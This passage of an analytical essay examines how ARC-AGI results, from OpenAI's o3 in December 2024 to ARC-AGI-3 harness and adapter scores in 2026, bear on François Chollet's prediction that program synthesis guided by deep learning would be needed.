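| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Frieder | Several agents that write and test programs | 87.22% |

AlexNot's contribution looks smaller in this table than it does next to NVARC's 2025 contest score of 24.03%. The gain is about 2.6 points over the released version's average, and scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC system have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. More training on real tasks helped at least as much. Case and Danger showed that symbolic search can solve some of these puzzles with very little compute, but their combined score is weak evidence that adding such search to a neural system helps.

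The systems that check programs score well above those that only predict grids. They also use much larger networks that reason at length before answering, so the table does not isolate the effect of writing programs. The last two rows share an LLM but differ by 30 points, which shows that the rest of the system also matters a great deal. Frieder credits many choices, including reinforcement learning on the agents' own past runs, and concludes that no single component explains the score.

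Still, Frieder's system is recognisably what Chollet had in mind, with a neural network proposing programs and an exact check rejecting the bad ones. But in Chollet's sketch, a search algorithm controlled the process and a network guided it. In 2026 the LLM controls what to write, what to test and when to start again, using the interpreter as one of its tools.

### Writing down the rules of a game

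ARC-AGI-3 gives a player no starting examples, so a program has to account for what the player has seen so far. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that uses an LLM to build such a program. The LLM decides which parts of the screen are objects, then writes the game's rules as code that predicts the effect of each action. Schema tests those predictions against the record of play, and the LLM revises the program if any fail. When the predictions hold, the LLM uses the program to plan its moves before making them in the game.

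GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the harness must account for nearly all of the difference. Some of the difference may have come from reruns, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that code helps because an agent can run a rule written as a script, unlike one written in prose, against everything that has happened so far. If the results don't match, the agent learns that the rule is wrong.

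Tufa Labs' "The Duck", one of three winners of a mid-contest prize in June, also used code. According to ARC Prize (2026), it was the only winner that played by writing and running Python, while the other two chose actions directly. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. Frieder's agents, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, likewise keep confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Their weights do not change in response to the test games.

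Writing code is not sufficient, though. Like The Duck, an agent called Sarbloh writes a model of each game in Python, but it scored 13.7 times as high with the same LLM and hardware. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the difference to better perception of the grid. In Chollet's terms, the value-centric half of The Duck limited the program-centric half.

### Whether the program has to be explicit

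The contest results of 2024 and 2025 fit poorly with Chollet's prediction because the winners adapted neural networks to each task and wrote no programs. The results of smaller systems fit poorly with it too. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters and no prior training, learns from one puzzle at a time and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. In 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

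Chollet can reply, as he did to Patel, that test-time training is itself program synthesis. But he would then give up the contrast that made his proposal distinctive, because test-time training uses gradient descent, which he argued in the keynote was the wrong tool for program-centric abstraction.

A better defence is that explicit programs should generalise further. Ouellette tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025), a controlled experiment on puzzles that required new combinations of operations. A network that built a program step by step, with access to each step's result, composed new solutions better than test-time fine-tuning did. He concluded that fine-tuning mainly helped a model use knowledge it already had. This supports Chollet's original distinction, though one experiment on purpose-built puzzles cannot settle how the methods compare in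 large systems.

By 2026, agents that wrote and tested programs on the contest hardware had overtaken the published systems that relied on test-time training, which supported Chollet's argument. He and his colleagues had not foreseen this in January 2025, when they expected test-time training to become the main way for LLM-based systems to handle tasks outside their training data.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the largest commercial models, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. This again complicates the case for program synthesis, because a strong enough model may be able to keep a game's rules in that reasoning without a harness that makes it write them out as a program.

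## What o3's December 2024 scores showed

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize had tested it on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at two levels of computing power. The model produced six samples, or separate attempts, per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

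| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per task | about $27 | about $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The larger run used about 170 times as much computing and cut the error rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If halving it again took another 170-fold increase, the cost would have been nearly $800,000 per task, compared with the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people. Two results are too few to establish such a pattern, however.

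The costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize recalculated them in March 2025 using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and again in December 2025 using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The table shows the December 2025 estimates.

o3 scored 87.5%, above the 85% threshold, but did not win the main prize because it was not open source and ran only on OpenAI's servers. The cheaper run took first place on the public leaderboard, which capped spending at $10,000.

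Earlier OpenAI models had scored far lower. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and o1 reached at most 32%. But the scores are not fully comparable, because OpenAI had included 75% of ARC's public training tasks in o3's training data. Those tasks are meant for training, and an OpenAI researcher said they were a tiny fraction of the data. Still, ARC Prize had no version of o3 trained without them to test, so it could not tell how much they had helped.

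### Chollet's reading on the day

In June, Chollet had told Patel that if a model scored 80%, he would want to know how. He gave his answer in ARC Prize's post within hours of the announcement. He called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

Chollet thought o3 could combine several stored programs into a new one for a new task, whereas earlier LLMs could only fetch a stored program and apply it. He suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each describing steps that might solve the puzzle, while a second model scored how promising they were. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which searches a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the most promising branches. If a chain of thought is a program written in English, o3 was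 doing the kind of program search guided by deep learning that he had called for in Seattle.

He also argued that the result supported his case against scaling. He wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these scores, and concluded that "architecture is everything".

Chollet conceded that o3 differed from his proposal in two ways. First, its programs are in English, so a computer cannot run them on the example grids to check whether they work. Another model has to judge them, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. Second, he believed that o3 had learned to reason from examples that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

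### Did o3 search for programs?

Chollet acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler account on the same day, saying that o1 was just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 came from scaling up that training. On this account, the model writes its chain of thought from beginning to end like any other text. It may backtrack after a mistake, but no separate algorithm keeps a tree of alternatives.

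The token counts in ARC Prize's table fit McAleese's account. They work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both runs, so the extra money bought more attempts of the same length rather than a deeper search within each one. A system can turn many attempts into one answer by taking a vote. It can also use a model to rank them, as OpenAI had done in one test of o1 on a mathematics exam. The second model in Chollet's account may therefore have existed, but only to choose among finished answers.

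Better evidence came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes how to get long reasoning from an ordinary LLM with quite simple reinforcement learning:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question.
2. Have it write a group of solutions, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward solutions that reach the correct answer in the required format.
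4. Adjust the weights so that the better solutions in the group become more likely.

DeepSeek first did this without showing the model any human-written reasoning. As training went on, the chains of thought grew longer and the model began to recheck its own steps. Its score on a competition mathematics exam, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried an AlphaZero-style tree search and reported that it failed. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers could not train a good enough model to judge partial solutions.

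R1 shows that long, self-correcting reasoning does not require the search procedure Chollet described. But OpenAI may have built o3 differently, and R1 scored only about 16% on ARC-AGI-1. The released version of o3 also scored well above other models that wrote a single chain of thought. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) puts most of those models at around 30% or below. ARC Prize thought OpenAI might have used a more advanced way of sampling answers, but had no details of the design. It therefore remains possible that o3 used the kind of search Chollet described, although McAleese's statement makes this unlikely.

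DeepSeek's result also narrows the second difference Chollet had conceded, because a model can learn to reason from automatic rewards, without human-labelled reasoning, in fields where a machine can check the answers. In that respect, reasoning models are closer to AlphaZero than he had thought.

The claim that "architecture is everything" holds up less well. R1 kept the transformer architecture of the LLM it started from, and if McAleese was right, o3 may have done so too. The changes were in the training and in the amount of reasoning before an answer. This is consistent with Chollet's claim that more pretraining would not be enough, but it does not show that progress needed a different kind of system.

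### Whether a chain of thought is a program

Even if Chollet had guessed the mechanism correctly, his reading would make the prediction too easy to confirm. He had already counted test-time training as a program. If a chain of thought counts too, then nearly any system that does some work on a puzzle before answering confirms the prediction.

Chollet's best reply is that his forecast ruled out a larger LLM solving the puzzles by answering directly, and GPT-4.5 did not solve them. He could add that reasoning models behave like program searchers, whatever their internal workings, because they propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it. ARC Prize (2025) quotes several examples of this reasoning in its review of the year. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 drops an idea because it "fails the complete set requirement" and decides to look again at how the boxes are arranged.

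The reply supports the general claim that models must work out something new during the test, but it does not establish that they must search over discrete programs, which was the distinctive part of the proposal. An ordinary program has a fixed meaning and gives the same output each time it runs, whereas an LLM can fail to follow its own instructions.

Another example in the same review counts against treating the whole chain as a program. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning to solve an ARC task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same one. The puzzle's rule cannot have been over a thousand times longer for one model than for the other, so most of the longer text must have been exploration and checking. It makes more sense to say that a chain of thought can contain a search, and sometimes a short program that the search found.

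Chollet had expected the breakthrough to come from an outsider, but o3 came from OpenAI, the best known of the big labs.

### The released o3 and ARC-AGI-2

The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December 2024. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had less computing power for each answer, could accept images and had further training for chat and other products. The company had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some from the internet.

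| Setting of the released o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |

At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, too few for a fair score. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished tended to be the easier ones.

The drop from 75.7% to 53% does not show how much the ARC training had helped in December, because OpenAI had also changed the model and the computing budget. The released model was not trained directly on the tasks but still scored ten times as high as GPT-4o, so training on ARC cannot explain the whole advance.

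Chollet had forecast in December that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large budget, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released model scored below 3%. Its ability to handle new tasks was evidently much narrower than its ARC-AGI-1 score suggested.

That gap closed within about a year. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, less than the released o3 cost at its medium setting. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes the benchmark as "almost saturated" by March 2026, and the best commercial score has since risen to 95.8%. These models were still LLMs that reasoned before answering, and some of the gain may have come from ARC-like training data.

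### ARC-AGI-3 and what a model is allowed to remember

Scores fell when the benchmark changed to games without instructions. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified model scored 0.51% at the launch in March 2026. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

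The test software caused part of the difficulty. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

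Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

Chollet largely accepted the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but not to general settings that any customer could use. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which handles a model's memory much as Bigio and Sanders did. In the table, the September figures come from ARC Prize and the December figures come from Faisal.

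| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The standard column is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter column is arguably better for comparing models with people, since human players do not forget their plans after every move.

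The size of the gap also indicates where the model adapts to a game. Its weights stay the same throughout the game under either harness, so whatever it learns about the game must be in its accumulated text and preserved reasoning. The harness determines how much of that is kept. The model gained the ability to learn this way during training.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this explanation. On the standard harness, where the model had to keep rediscovering the rules, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, which let it retain the rules, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up, so extra reasoning on each move made hardly any difference.

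Entrants in the 2026 contest kept this knowledge elsewhere. Frieder's agents tried a few moves at a time and saved what they learned to files, which they could still read after older text had dropped out of the model's input. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the top paper prize for a method that lets a model use code to search its full history of play.

This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2024 view that an ordinary LLM is frozen when it answers. Its weights still don't change, but the system as a whole learns the game.

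Astra's notes nevertheless give Chollet's program reading its best support so far. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts in a line of symbols, then listed which control performed each operation. Such notes work much more like a program than English prose does. They also predict what a move will do, so making the move can show that they are wrong. This partly removes the first difference Chollet had conceded, that nothing outside the model could test o3's programs.

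Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the notes "extraordinarily" vindicating because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, or much about how the system worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. If those were the main methods, Astra learned to write symbolic models without engineers building in a symbolic component. Marcus and Chollet would then be right that such models are useful, but wrong if they thought deep learning could not produce them.

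### How Chollet's view has moved

Chollet changed his mind about what LLM-based systems could do faster than he changed his definition of AGI. In August 2024 he doubted that LLMs had any real ability to reason. That December he wrote that o3 fixed the basic limitation of LLMs, and in January 2026 he and his co-authors credited reasoning systems with some fluid intelligence.

He then underestimated the pace of progress on his new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, shortly before its release, he expected it to last about a year, according to posts quoted in a forum thread started by intenex. He warned that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted it. When Astra's results appeared in September, he wrote that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated". That comparison relies on the adapter score, because the benchmark was still some way from solved on the standard harness.

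Astra also led him to bring forward his AGI forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which does not give the new date. OpenAI had linked the model to AGI, but ARC Prize did not go that far. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

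In the o3 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Ordinary people may not find those easy either, and then a low AI score would no longer show the gap he described.
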